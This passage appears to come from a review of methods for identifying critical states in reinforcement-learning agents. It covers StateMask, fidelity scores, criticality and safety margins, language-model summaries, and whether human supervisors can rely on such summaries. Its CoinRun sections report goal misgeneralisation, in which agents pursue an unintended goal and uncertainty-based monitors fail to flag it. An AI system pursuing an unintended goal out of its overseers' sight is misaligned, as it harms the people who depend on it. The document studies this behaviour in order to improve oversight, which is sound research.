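Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, build the intervention into the ranking itself. They leave the finished agent unchanged and train a second one, the mask, which outputs 0 or 1 at every step. If it outputs 0, the agent's action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random different action replaces it. The mask's goal is to interfere without changing the expected return, η:

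minimise |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

A state's importance is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there. In Pong, the mask can safely randomise the agent's actions while the ball flies towards the opponent, but must leave them unchanged when the ball comes back. The method needs only the agent's observations and actions, so it would not repeat the mistake about the left lane, which came from a bad value estimate.

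A mask that never interfered would preserve the return perfectly but reveal nothing. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues require the mask to output 1 in at least a certain share of steps, which they implement as a bonus for interfering. They set the bonus to zero in five of their ten games, so in those games the mask had no incentive to interfere wherever it could. They report that varying the bonus made little difference to the fidelity scores in the two games where they tested this.

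They then played 500 rounds of each game with and without the mask. The average return differed by a mean of 5.17 per cent across the ten games, from zero in CartPole to 14.98 per cent in the card game DouDizhu, where the mask evidently interfered in some steps that mattered.

The objective uses an absolute value so that an increase in return counts as a change, just as a decrease does. A mask trained to get the highest possible return would instead randomise the agent's actions in a state where the agent plays worse than random. That state would then count as unimportant, although it is the one a person looking for faults most needs to see. Cheng and colleagues tried both objectives and found that the one with the absolute value gave higher fidelity for poorly trained agents. But gains and losses can still cancel out. If random actions lower the return by 0.3 in one state and raise it by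 0.3 in another, the mask can randomise both without changing the total. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such pairs.

Later work has mostly made the mask more efficient to train or applied it more widely. *RICE* (2024) trains it with a standard algorithm and a reward for every step in which it outputs 1. According to the paper, this is much more efficient and gives similar fidelity. *RICE* also starts further training from the most important states to help agents that have stopped improving. *MAGIC-MASK* extends the idea to several agents, which share information about the states where the mask interferes.

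### The fidelity score

For their fidelity test, Cheng and colleagues take the K per cent of steps with the highest importance and find the longest unbroken run among them, l steps long. They replay the episode up to that run, replace the agent's actions for l steps, and then let the agent carry on. If d is the change in reward, d_max the largest possible change and L the length of the episode, the score is

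log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

A higher score means the run had a larger effect for its length. The table shows the scores, calculated with natural logarithms, for three runs in a Pong rally of 200 steps with a reward of 0 or 1.

| Length of run | Average change in reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.8 | 2.08 |
| 10 steps | 0.6 | 2.48 |
| 1 step | 0.1 | 3.00 |

The highest score goes to a single step that changes the result only one time in ten. A viewer would surely learn more from the run of 20 steps, in which the agent usually wins or loses the rally. The formula also gives minus infinity when the reward stays the same, so in a game with only two results, one has to average over several replays before taking the logarithm.

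Cheng and colleagues calculated scores for 500 episodes per game, with K at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. StateMask had the highest score in all ten games. They compared it with three other methods, and not with randomly chosen steps:

- EDGE
- a ranking by the value of the state, V(s)
- a ranking by the highest action value minus the average

The StateMask paper attributes the ranking by state value to HIGHLIGHTS and to Huang and colleagues' paper on critical states, but neither used it. The HIGHLIGHTS score can be zero in a state of very high value, such as one where the agent is certain to win, so outperforming the ranking by state value doesn't show that StateMask beats HIGHLIGHTS. Ranking by the highest value minus the average is much closer to Huang and colleagues' formula, so StateMask's advantage over that ranking is more informative.

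The paper shows the fidelity scores only in charts, but gives numbers for a related experiment. Cheng and colleagues attacked each agent during the 10 per cent of steps that a method ranked highest, and measured how far its win rate fell. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the agent is a simulated humanoid that has to run past an opponent.

| Game | EDGE | State value | Highest minus average | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
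| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

The figures are percentage points. In Pong, the steps that StateMask selected almost entirely determined whether the agent won, since attacking it at those steps took away almost all of its wins. Attacking it at the steps chosen by state value took away hardly any. The differences between methods are much smaller in Connect 4 and StarCraft II, and the StarCraft II results varied by 6 to 14 points between repetitions.

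Attacking more steps makes the methods harder to tell apart. With 30 per cent of steps under attack, the StarCraft II agent lost 97 points with all four methods. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the results for three of the four were within a tenth of a point of each other. A fidelity test is therefore most informative about a ranking when it replaces few actions, which is also the relevant case for a summary that shows only a few states.

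The steps that decide the outcome are not necessarily the ones where the agent makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues gave their agents extra training from the start of the most critical run of steps in each episode. Training from the runs StateMask chose improved the agents more than training from those chosen by other methods, but win rates rose by only 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games for which the main results report them. This may be because the agents already handled most of their decisive moments well.

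### Several random actions in a row

One late decision rarely matters to a car that makes ten a second, as the discussion of importance formulas showed. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by defining criticality as the loss from n consecutive random actions:

c(t, n) = E[return with the agent's own actions] − E[return with n random actions from step t]

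Suppose a car approaches a queue of stationary traffic with an expected return of 10. One random action reduces this to 9.8, four reduce it to 8, and sixteen reduce it to −20. The criticality is 0.2, 2 or 30, depending on the number of random actions, n. It is in the same units as the reward, so an operator can understand it without knowing anything about the agent's network.

Conversely, an operator can ask how many random actions the car can take before the expected loss exceeds a given tolerance. Grushin and colleagues call this number the *safety margin*. Using the three figures above, the margin is one action for a tolerance of 1 and four actions for a tolerance of 5.

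Measuring criticality requires a simulator that can return to a saved state. From each saved state, Grushin and colleagues ran at least ten trials for each value of n, continuing until they were 95 per cent confident of being within 0.2 of the true figure. Two games with two agents each took about a week on one computer. This is far too slow for supervising an agent live, so they also used a quick proxy. For an agent trained with A3C, the proxy was the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest action probabilities. For one trained with APE-X, a relative of the Deep Q-Network, it was the highest action value minus the lowest, the same formula as in HIGHLIGHTS.

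They linked the two measures using 1,000 pairs of values for each agent and game. For each level of the proxy, they estimated a limit that the true criticality should stay below 95 per cent of the time, and used it to calculate a cautious safety margin. On held-out pairs, the true criticality stayed below the limit 93 to 100 per cent of the time.

These measurements also show how well the value formulas estimate criticality. In Beamrider, a space shooter, one random action had little effect on the A3C agent unless the proxy was high, but sixteen random actions in a row usually did damage even when the proxy was low. An agent can also play almost perfectly and still give misleading importance scores. In Pong, the A3C agent won almost every point, yet its proxy seriously underestimated the criticality of some situations with middling values.

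Grushin and colleagues then checked whether the proxy was high just before the Beamrider agents died. For the A3C agent, 47 per cent of deaths came just after a moment with a proxy value in the top 5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the APE-X agent. Both results are well above chance, since about 5 per cent of deaths would follow such moments if the proxy were unrelated to dying. Grushin and colleagues say that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent roughly half of an agent's errors, but this is based on the A3C result. For the APE-X agent, which used the HIGHLIGHTS formula, a supervisor watching only the top 5 per cent would have missed the moments just before 78 per cent of deaths.

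The warning also comes late. The table gives average safety margins with a tolerance of 1.

| Moment | APE-X | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| Four steps before death | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Two steps before death | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| One step before death | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Four steps before the APE-X agent dies, its margin is barely below average. Grushin and colleagues did not test whether a person taking over at any of these moments could still have saved either agent. This matters less to someone studying a recording, who can go back and watch the preceding steps.

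The definition of criticality also has a problem. It measures how much return is lost when a random action replaces the agent's, so it is positive only where the agent does better than random. At the cliff edge, two of the vehicle's actions are worth 8 and 7.9, and the third, driving off, is worth −12. If the agent always drives off, its return is −12, while a random action is worth 1.3 on average. The criticality is then −13.3, which would imply that there is no need to watch the agent there.

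Grushin and colleagues recognise this problem but hope that the proxy will remain high in such cases, because the agent has learned from similar situations that the choice matters. This is plausible if the agent only slips occasionally, but if it has wrongly learned that the cliff is harmless, the proxy will be low there. Comparing random actions with the best possible policy would solve the problem, but if that policy were available, it could be used instead of the faulty agent.

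### Objections to the tests

One objection is that random actions can take an agent into states it would never otherwise reach. A humanoid robot whose joints all move at random will probably fall over, and if the agent has never learned to get up, the test will record a large loss. That loss reflects how poorly the agent recovers as well as how much the original choice mattered. Grushin and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pong, where the APE-X agent sometimes seemed confused after a series of random actions and lost a second point after it regained control. Oddly, in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

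Comparing the selected steps with randomly chosen ones removes only part of the problem. Random actions lead to unfamiliar states in both cases, but a humanoid in mid-stride falls more easily than one standing still. Replacing the agent's action with its second choice would produce more realistic mistakes, but would miss states like the cliff edge, where the second choice is also safe. Grushin and colleagues also considered using the action that the agent rates worst, but decided against it because the agent may be wrong about which action that is.

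A step may also matter only in combination with others. Suppose a car has two chances to brake before a junction:

| Actions replaced | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| First chance only | 10 |
| Second chance only | 10 |
| Both | −100 |

If an agent has two chances to brake and either is enough, a test that changes one step at a time will find that neither matters. Replacing several actions in a row solves this if the two chances are close together, which is a good reason to prefer Grushin and colleagues' measure to one based on single steps. If they are a hundred steps apart, a run of 32 random actions is too short to cover both. StateMask can change the actions at both points, so it can learn that at least one of them has to be left alone. But its objective doesn't reward protecting more than one, or determine which one to protect. A viewer might then see one chance to brake labelled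 critical and the other unimportant, although they are exactly alike.

Most fidelity tests also check only the states that a method selects. If an agent has ten kinds of decisive situation and a summary shows five, replacing the actions in those five will still greatly reduce the agent's performance, and the test will not reveal that the other five are missing. Grushin and colleagues raise this objection against earlier tests, including EDGE's. They measured true criticality at moments with low proxy values as well as high ones. When the proxy misses many critical moments, their safety margins shrink, which errs on the side of caution by making safe situations look risky.

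Finally, a person may learn little from the selected states even when a high score shows that they matter to the agent's result. In one game of Tic-Tac-Toe, StateMask selected only the agent's last move, which won the game. The choice is reasonable, because the opponent would have won if the agent had moved differently. But a viewer would learn only that the agent completes a row when it can, which they would already expect of a trained player.

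Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shoot-out, with the critical steps highlighted by each of the four methods, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal agent, 71 per cent chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59 per cent did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method helps people understand an agent's policy better, but they asked only whether the explanations agreed with what participants already believed. If an agent plays strangely, a faithful explanation ought to surprise people. Almost three in ten participants were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, so their intuitions may not be typical.

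Fidelity tests are still useful for ruling summaries out. If random actions in the supposedly critical states make no difference, those states are not critical, however much people like the clips. Researchers can establish this without recruiting participants. Cheng and colleagues accept that showing people the selected states may not be the best way to explain an agent, and suggest converting the states into strategies that people can understand.

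### Checking a summary written in words

A language model can also summarise an agent by describing its strategies. Unlike a video clip, which records what the agent did, this text may describe something that never happened. People in Admoni and colleagues' user study preferred such text to video, so checking it is more important.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Admoni and colleagues compared the model's text with summaries by six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Each expert watched about two minutes of video per agent and described its behaviour, following instructions similar to the model's prompt. The researchers then broke all the summaries into key points and calculated two scores:

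- *Recall* is the share of an expert's points that also appear in the model's summary.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's points that an expert accepts. For this, the experts also judged the points they had not mentioned themselves.

A full match counts as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. If the model makes 13 points and an expert fully agrees with eight and partly with two, the precision is 9/13, or 0.69, which is the lowest precision that any expert's answers produced.

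| Agent's task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, wide view | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock a door, narrow view | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Avoid moving obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Get past lava | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Find a way past walls | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.819 |

Each row averages the scores of three experts, who sometimes disagreed considerably. For the first agent, recall was 0.50 with one expert's summary and 0.92 with another's.

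An average precision of 0.82 means that nearly a fifth of the credit was missing. Admoni and colleagues think that invented content was rare. Their one example is a claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which none of the experts accepted. But an unmatched statement could still be true, because the language model worked from 50 recorded episodes and could have described something that did not occur in the experts' two minutes.

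The scores may also be too high because the experts judged many of the points only after reading them, as did the people who rated ready-made descriptions of the Ninja clusters. Some of the points would be true of almost any competent agent. For example, the summary for the lava task describes the agent as consistently avoiding lava, and this agent succeeded in all 500 test episodes. Since the prompt describes the task, the language model could probably have written that sentence without any recordings. A useful control would be to give the model only the task description and measure how much precision falls. The comparison also left out the randomly moving agent, which would have been a good test of whether the model reports nonexistent patterns.

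Some sentences can be checked without experts. The summary of the door-opening agent with a wide view gives an average of 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average over 500 episodes was 20.25. Counting turns in new mazes could similarly show whether the agent with a narrow view follows the wall on its right. But the sentence about checking for walls describes how the agent reaches its decisions, so watching the agent can't confirm it. Testing it would require changing the walls that the agent sees and observing whether its actions change.

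## Whether a few critical states justify trust

Someone who has watched a summary has seen what the agent does in perhaps ten states and must decide whether to rely on it in thousands of others. Huang and colleagues argue that ten may be enough for a person who supervises the agent and can take control at any moment.

### Three cases and five premises

The argument compares two sets of states: those that the user considers critical, and those that are critical according to the agent's own policy or action values. Huang and colleagues assume that the user is an expert at the task. Before using the agent, the user watches what it does in its critical states. The user rejects it if an action is wrong, if a state plainly doesn't belong there or if an obvious one is missing. If the user accepts the agent, any state it meets later falls into one of three cases:

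| Critical to the user | Critical to the agent | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the agent alone, because the choice of action doesn't matter |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the agent alone, because the user has seen and approved what it does |
| Yes | No | Take over immediately |

Suppose a driver has seen a summary of a car's critical states, in which the car stops for red lights and for pedestrians on crossings. At the next red light, the driver can leave the car in control. If a child runs out from between parked cars, the driver should take over, because the summary included nothing similar. Without the summary, the driver could not tell which of these situations the car can handle.

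The argument depends on at least five premises, some of which Huang and colleagues leave implicit:

1. A few states contain most of what matters about the agent's behaviour.
2. The agent's own values or policy entropy pick out those states.
3. The recorded runs contain them.
4. The viewer notices wrong actions and missing states.
5. The agent will behave in new conditions as it did in the recordings.

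### Harm outside the critical states

Huang and colleagues say that users, by definition, don't care what the agent does in states that aren't critical to them. But a person who calls an empty road uncritical is assuming that the car will do something sensible there. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a car they had trained in a simulator sometimes braked on empty roads for no reason. A passenger would care about that, especially with another car close behind.

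Harm can also build up through many choices that each matter very little. Amir and Amir give the example of a car in a city, where a turn matters little if the car can take the next one and arrive at about the same time. Missing a motorway exit matters more because it can cause a long delay. But if the car loses 30 seconds at each of 40 turns, it arrives 20 minutes late, which may be as bad as missing the exit. A summary of critical states would probably omit all 40 turns.

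The agent is also more likely to choose wrongly at the turns than at the exit. If its value estimates are off by the equivalent of a minute, it may well choose the slower of two routes that differ by 30 seconds, but it will still choose correctly at the exit. Small errors in the value estimates therefore cause harm mostly in states that rank low on importance. Grushin and colleagues' measure, which replaces several actions in a row, would not detect this harm if the turns are spread over an hour.

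Average journey times would show the delay even though no single clip does, so a user who has both the average and the critical states is better off than a user with only one of them. But an overall score catches such a problem only if it measures the harm in question. If nobody measures brake wear, a car that always brakes slightly too hard will look fine in both the score and the critical states.

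Huang and colleagues claim only that many tasks have few critical states. This is plausible when the task is to avoid collisions, but false when penalties accumulate.

### Dangers missing from the agent's values

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step into the road. The car's estimates of its action values are wrong for one of its three actions:

| Action | Agent's estimate | True value |
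|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 9 | −10 |
| Brake | 9 | 9 |
| Move to the next lane | 9 | 9 |

The true difference between the best and worst actions is 19, nearly as much as at the cliff edge discussed earlier. But the agent estimates it as 0, and every other importance measure based on its action values is also 0. A softmax policy would choose each action a third of the time, which gives maximum entropy, so the entropy test would not flag the state either. The car would hold its speed one time in three and probably hit the pedestrian when it did.

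A mistake would be easier to find if the agent estimated that one action was much better than the others. If the estimates were 9 for holding speed and −5 for the other two actions, the state would have an importance of 14 and might well appear in the summary, where the viewer would see the car drive straight at a pedestrian. Summaries based on the agent's values are therefore better at exposing mistakes about which action is best than failures to learn that the choice matters.

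Huang and colleagues have a reply, because they intend the agent's critical states to reveal what it has failed to learn. The user considers the pedestrian at the kerb critical and the agent does not, so the user should take over. This is a good reply if the user remembers that the summary contained no such state and reacts in time, but it relies on the user to notice the most dangerous gaps.

The values can also come from another source, such as a human expert or several other agents. Other agents help only if they have learned something that this one has not. If ten agents trained in a simulator where nobody ever steps off the kerb, all ten may give holding speed a value of 9.

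Some of the methods described earlier also avoid relying on the agent's own values, because they rank states by how well they predict the return. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) reports that disturbing a Pong agent's actions in the 30 states ranked highest by a video-based method reduced the agent's win rate more than disturbing them in the states chosen by EDGE. The video-based method can also work for agents it has not seen, but only if the videos cover the range of states in the environment.

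### Defining a critical situation by its outcome

Designers who know what kind of harm they want to avoid can look for it directly. Gros, Groß and colleagues did this in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025) for a car on a simulated grid of streets with traffic, ice, sand and broken road. They call a situation critical if a crash will follow within D steps unless at least one vehicle changes its velocity. For example, if the car is moving at two cells per step and an oncoming vehicle six cells away is moving at one, they will meet in two steps, so D is 2.

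This definition would flag a car heading for another vehicle even if the agent valued all its actions at 9, because it depends on the vehicles' positions and velocities, not on the agent's estimates.

The researchers' software marks where such situations occurred on the map, using four rings for D = 0 (a crash), 1, 2 and 3. A user can filter the situations, for instance to see only those that ended in a crash, and then step through the whole run. The display also shows whether ice made the car slide somewhere unintended.

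Gros and colleagues tested the software on 68 students. Half used the full version, and the other half saw the same runs without the map of critical situations or details such as velocities and actions. In the first part, all students classified seven given situations, for example as an avoidable accident, an unavoidable accident or one the agent had prevented. Students with the full version did better on six of the seven, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

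In the second part, students had 30 minutes to find and explain their own example of each of the seven types. Those with the full version gave about 15 per cent more correct answers. They also explained 90 per cent of their correct answers accurately, which Gros and colleagues describe as a 22 per cent improvement. These differences were significant at the 99 per cent level.

The software clearly helped people find critical situations, which is what a safety inspector needs to do. It helped partly because it had already marked those situations, while the other group had to work out velocities by comparing one step with the next. There is weaker evidence that it helped people understand a situation they were shown. The study also didn't test whether anyone would use the car or take control of it.

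A definition based on outcomes covers only the harms that somebody thought of. Here it covers collisions with traffic in advance, but collisions with a wall only once they happen. It also doesn't measure whether the agent could have prevented the crash, as importance is meant to. But outcomes can reveal dangers that the agent's values miss, and a fidelity test can then check whether the agent's choice made a difference.

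### Situations missing from the recordings

Neither approach can select a state that never occurred in the recordings. HIGHLIGHTS drew its summaries from 50 simulated games. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in 1 per cent of episodes, independently of what happened in the others. The probability that none of the 50 episodes contains it is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so the recordings will probably miss it. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, one needs the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is 299 episodes. For a situation that arises in one episode in a thousand, the number is 2,995.

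If a fault never appears in 50 episodes, one can be 95 per cent confident only that it occurs in fewer than about 5.8 per cent of episodes. That may be reassuring for a computer game, but a fleet of cars making 10,000 journeys a day could still have hundreds of incidents daily.

A rare situation can be recorded and still be left out of the summary, which has room for only a few. Some faults, like the one Menkes and colleagues planted in a whole lane of a motorway, are common enough to appear in almost any recording. But in a car with a good safety record, people presumably worry most about the rare faults.

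For many agents, this problem is easy to solve by running more simulations. More simulations don't help with situations that the simulator never produces or that the agent never reaches. A well-trained agent may take almost the same route every time, in which case 10,000 recordings contain little more information than ten.

#### Generating new states

Rupprecht and colleagues produce new states with a generative model instead of waiting for them to occur. They train a neural network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play, in which it takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. The network compresses each frame into a description with 100 dimensions and learns to reconstruct the frame from it. Two adjustments make the reconstructions useful for studying the agent:

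- Errors count for more in the parts of the picture that influence the agent most. Otherwise the network might leave out the ball in Pong, which is only a few pixels across.
- The agent has to respond to the reconstruction as it does to the original.

Next, the software searches the space of descriptions for states with a chosen property. It might look for states where one action has a high value and another a low one, or where even the best action has a low value.

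In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player has to surface for air, the researchers took each action in turn and searched for states in which the agent valued it highly. For every action, many of the generated pictures showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, when going up was the only sensible move. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, and recordings confirmed that it usually died of suffocation. They admit that someone could have discovered this from the 10,000 frames, but a handful of generated pictures made it much easier.

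They also trained a car in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They generated 16 states in which the agent expected a low return. The images of these states contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the agent had not learned how serious hitting a person would be. When they tested it in a version of the simulator where pedestrians looked at their phones and stepped out without checking for traffic, it hit them.

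This is the best example of someone finding a blind spot from what a set of states leaves out. It is not a clean test of the agent's values, because the generator was trained on the same careful pedestrians and may have drawn no near-collisions simply because its training data contained none. Either way, the missing pictures pointed to a gap in the training, but establishing what the agent would do required a second simulator.

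The method produces pictures unlike those in its training data. In 73 per cent of generated samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the most similar training frame. But the pixels may differ only because the background does, and a generated state may be impossible in the environment.

#### Starting from unusual places

Frost and colleagues avoid impossible states by moving the agent through the environment. They let it act normally, pause it at a random point, and have a second policy steer it to an unusual state over a fixed number of steps. The agent then resumes control, and the viewer watches what it does from there. Every state in the clip is reachable, at least in the training environment.

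In their experiment, an agent on a small grid of four rooms had learned to reach a goal when it started in one room, but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten runs and then saw the agent start in the other room. They had to choose which of three videos showed what it really did next. Ten people saw each kind of summary:

| Runs shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4% |
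| Runs containing the states with the lowest policy entropy | 15% |
| Runs from unusual starting states | 36% |
| Guessing | 33% |

Participants who saw the summaries of critical states did worse than guessing. Neither the summaries nor the random runs showed the agent in the room used for the test. One of the wrong videos showed a policy that always succeeded, and people who had watched ten successes probably chose it. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

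People who saw the unusual starting states did significantly better than the others, but hardly better than chance. In a second task, 57 people predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from various starting points. They were right 63 to 69 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the three kinds of summary.

The samples were small, and the second policy was hand-written to spread the agent evenly over the grid, which would be much harder to do on a real road. The experiment therefore gives better evidence of the problem than of the solution. Frost and colleagues chose their clips from the unusual runs at random, so choosing the most important ones could improve the solution.

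### What the viewer has to notice

In Huang and colleagues' Pong experiment, people responded strongly to a wrong action but hardly at all to a missing critical state. The three-case argument depends on users noticing missing states, because that is how they know when to take over.

Huang and colleagues think the main drawback of their approach is the burden on the user. The user needs to know the task well, which they think is likely for drivers and factory engineers but less likely for people supervising more complex tasks. The user also has to work out from a few examples which other states the agent treats as critical.

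Even a perfect observer may be unable to work this out. The argument refers to all of the agent's critical states, but the driving summary showed only ten of 1,000. Suppose that 20 kinds of situation are critical to the user, the agent has learned 16 of them, and the summary shows ten of those 16. When one of the other ten kinds comes up, the user can't tell whether it is one of the six the agent has learned or one of the four it hasn't. A user who always takes over in these situations will do so unnecessarily in six kinds, and one who never does will be in danger in the other four.

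During the journey, software in the car could show the driver at any moment whether the agent treats the current state as critical, because Huang and colleagues' definitions need only the policy's output or the action values. The driver would no longer have to remember the summary or extrapolate from it. But a driver who sees the child at the same moment as the car still has to notice that the signal is missing, and has very little time to act.

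Huang and colleagues suggest showing viewers more examples when they extrapolate wrongly, which may be more practical. This would have to happen before the journey, and it would require testing what viewers expect the agent to do. Most summaries don't include such a test.

### The coin at the end of the level

The last premise can fail even if the recordings are complete and the viewer misses nothing. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. During training, it was always at the far right, next to a wall.

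When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but it had apparently learned to run to the right instead of to fetch the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

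Clips from the training levels can't show whether the agent is heading for the coin or just running right, because it would act the same way in all of them. Viewers who start out thinking that the coin is nine times as likely to be the goal would have no reason to change their minds after a thousand clips. They would learn much more from a single level with the coin in the middle.

Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's estimates of state value in 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. A state with a coin within reach would therefore be unlikely to stand out in a ranking based on these estimates.

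The value estimates in CoinRun also didn't match the policy. When the researchers made the wall at the end permeable, the estimates were highest just in front of it, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its values would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall. The Ninja agent was similarly influenced by the scenery, since its behaviour changed when it saw a wall.

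Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to use the agent's uncertainty as a warning. Their CoinRun agent asked a better-trained agent for help whenever its policy entropy, or one of four similar measures, suggested it was unsure. It rarely asked when it came across the misplaced coin, and usually asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

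To find out why, Trinh and colleagues used levels with misplaced coins to train two helpers to decide when the better agent should take over. One helper received the game screen as input, and the other received only the original agent's internal representation of it. The first handed over control in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second did so more often when the coin was absent (13.4 per cent) than when it was present (6.1 per cent). This suggests that the original agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no method based on the agent's internal state could warn a user about it.

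### What followed from CoinRun

The failure was fairly easy to prevent once people knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find them everywhere.

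The success rate alone can hide how little the coin affects what the agent does. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right, without using any input from the screen, got it in 55.50 per cent.

Later work shows that a few varied levels are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze tasks. In one, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training levels. The second task needed the same proportion, and the third only about 1 per cent.

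If the cheese is worth 1 point and is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that gets within 0.02 points of the best possible average may therefore never correct this behaviour. A summary has the same weakness, because there is a 95 per cent chance that five clips from randomly chosen levels include none where the cheese is away from the corner.

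Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore select training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, regret is near zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so training concentrates on levels where the cheese is elsewhere. This usually made agents more robust. But in a task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible return were poor.

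High-regret levels would also be useful in a summary, because they show where the agent falls short of what its designers wanted. Like the training method, such a summary would need a correct reward and a simulator that can produce those levels.

The training history may also help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to fetch objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Some agents were trained in two stages, with a different object in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 new environments. The agents' choices were mostly consistent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

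The agent's first stage of training still influenced its choices after the second. Shape generally mattered more than colour. By contrast, one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Guessing which feature an agent relies on is therefore risky. Brown and Young could predict a good deal from the order of the training tasks, but clips of the finished agent don't show that order.

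*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the more general point that if the training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The agent can also learn the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of how a model can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

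Behaviour in a summary should still usually carry over to new conditions if they resemble the recorded ones and the features that occurred together in training still do. A buyer can ask the developer which features those were and request clips in which they do not occur together.

### A good record with odd critical states

Huang and colleagues leave open whether a person should trust an agent that performs very well in training but has some critical states that make no sense to that person. They suspect not, because the agent probably doesn't understand the task and will fail in some situations outside its training.

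Their imaginary car, which treats stopping at an empty crossing as critical, shows how this could happen. If pedestrians in training always used crossings, the car could have learned to stop for the markings instead of for people. This would explain why it stops at empty crossings and why none of its critical states involves a pedestrian elsewhere. It would perform well in training but hit people who crossed in the middle of a street.

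The evidence from real agents is limited. The worse of Huang and colleagues' two driving policies had some unnecessary critical states and failed in simple traffic, which fits the hunch. But this comparison covers only two policies, and the failures occurred in the simulator where the policies were trained.

An odd critical state can also have a harmless explanation. The agent may have a bad estimate for an action it rarely takes, like the earlier car's estimate for moving into an empty left lane. Or the agent may be right and the person wrong, which is quite possible in a game the agent plays better than its viewers.

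A fidelity test can help distinguish these explanations. If random actions in the odd state greatly reduce the return, the state matters and the person may have something to learn. If they make no difference, the agent's values are wrong there, and the next step is to find out whether the policy depends on the same mistake. For the car at the empty crossing, that means removing the markings and adding a pedestrian. Until someone has done this, it seems reasonable to trust the agent only in conditions like those where it has performed well.

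The reverse inference is much weaker. Sensible actions in critical states are not good evidence that an agent will cope with new conditions. The CoinRun agent's critical states from its training levels would presumably have shown well-timed jumps over enemies and gaps, giving a viewer no reason to object.
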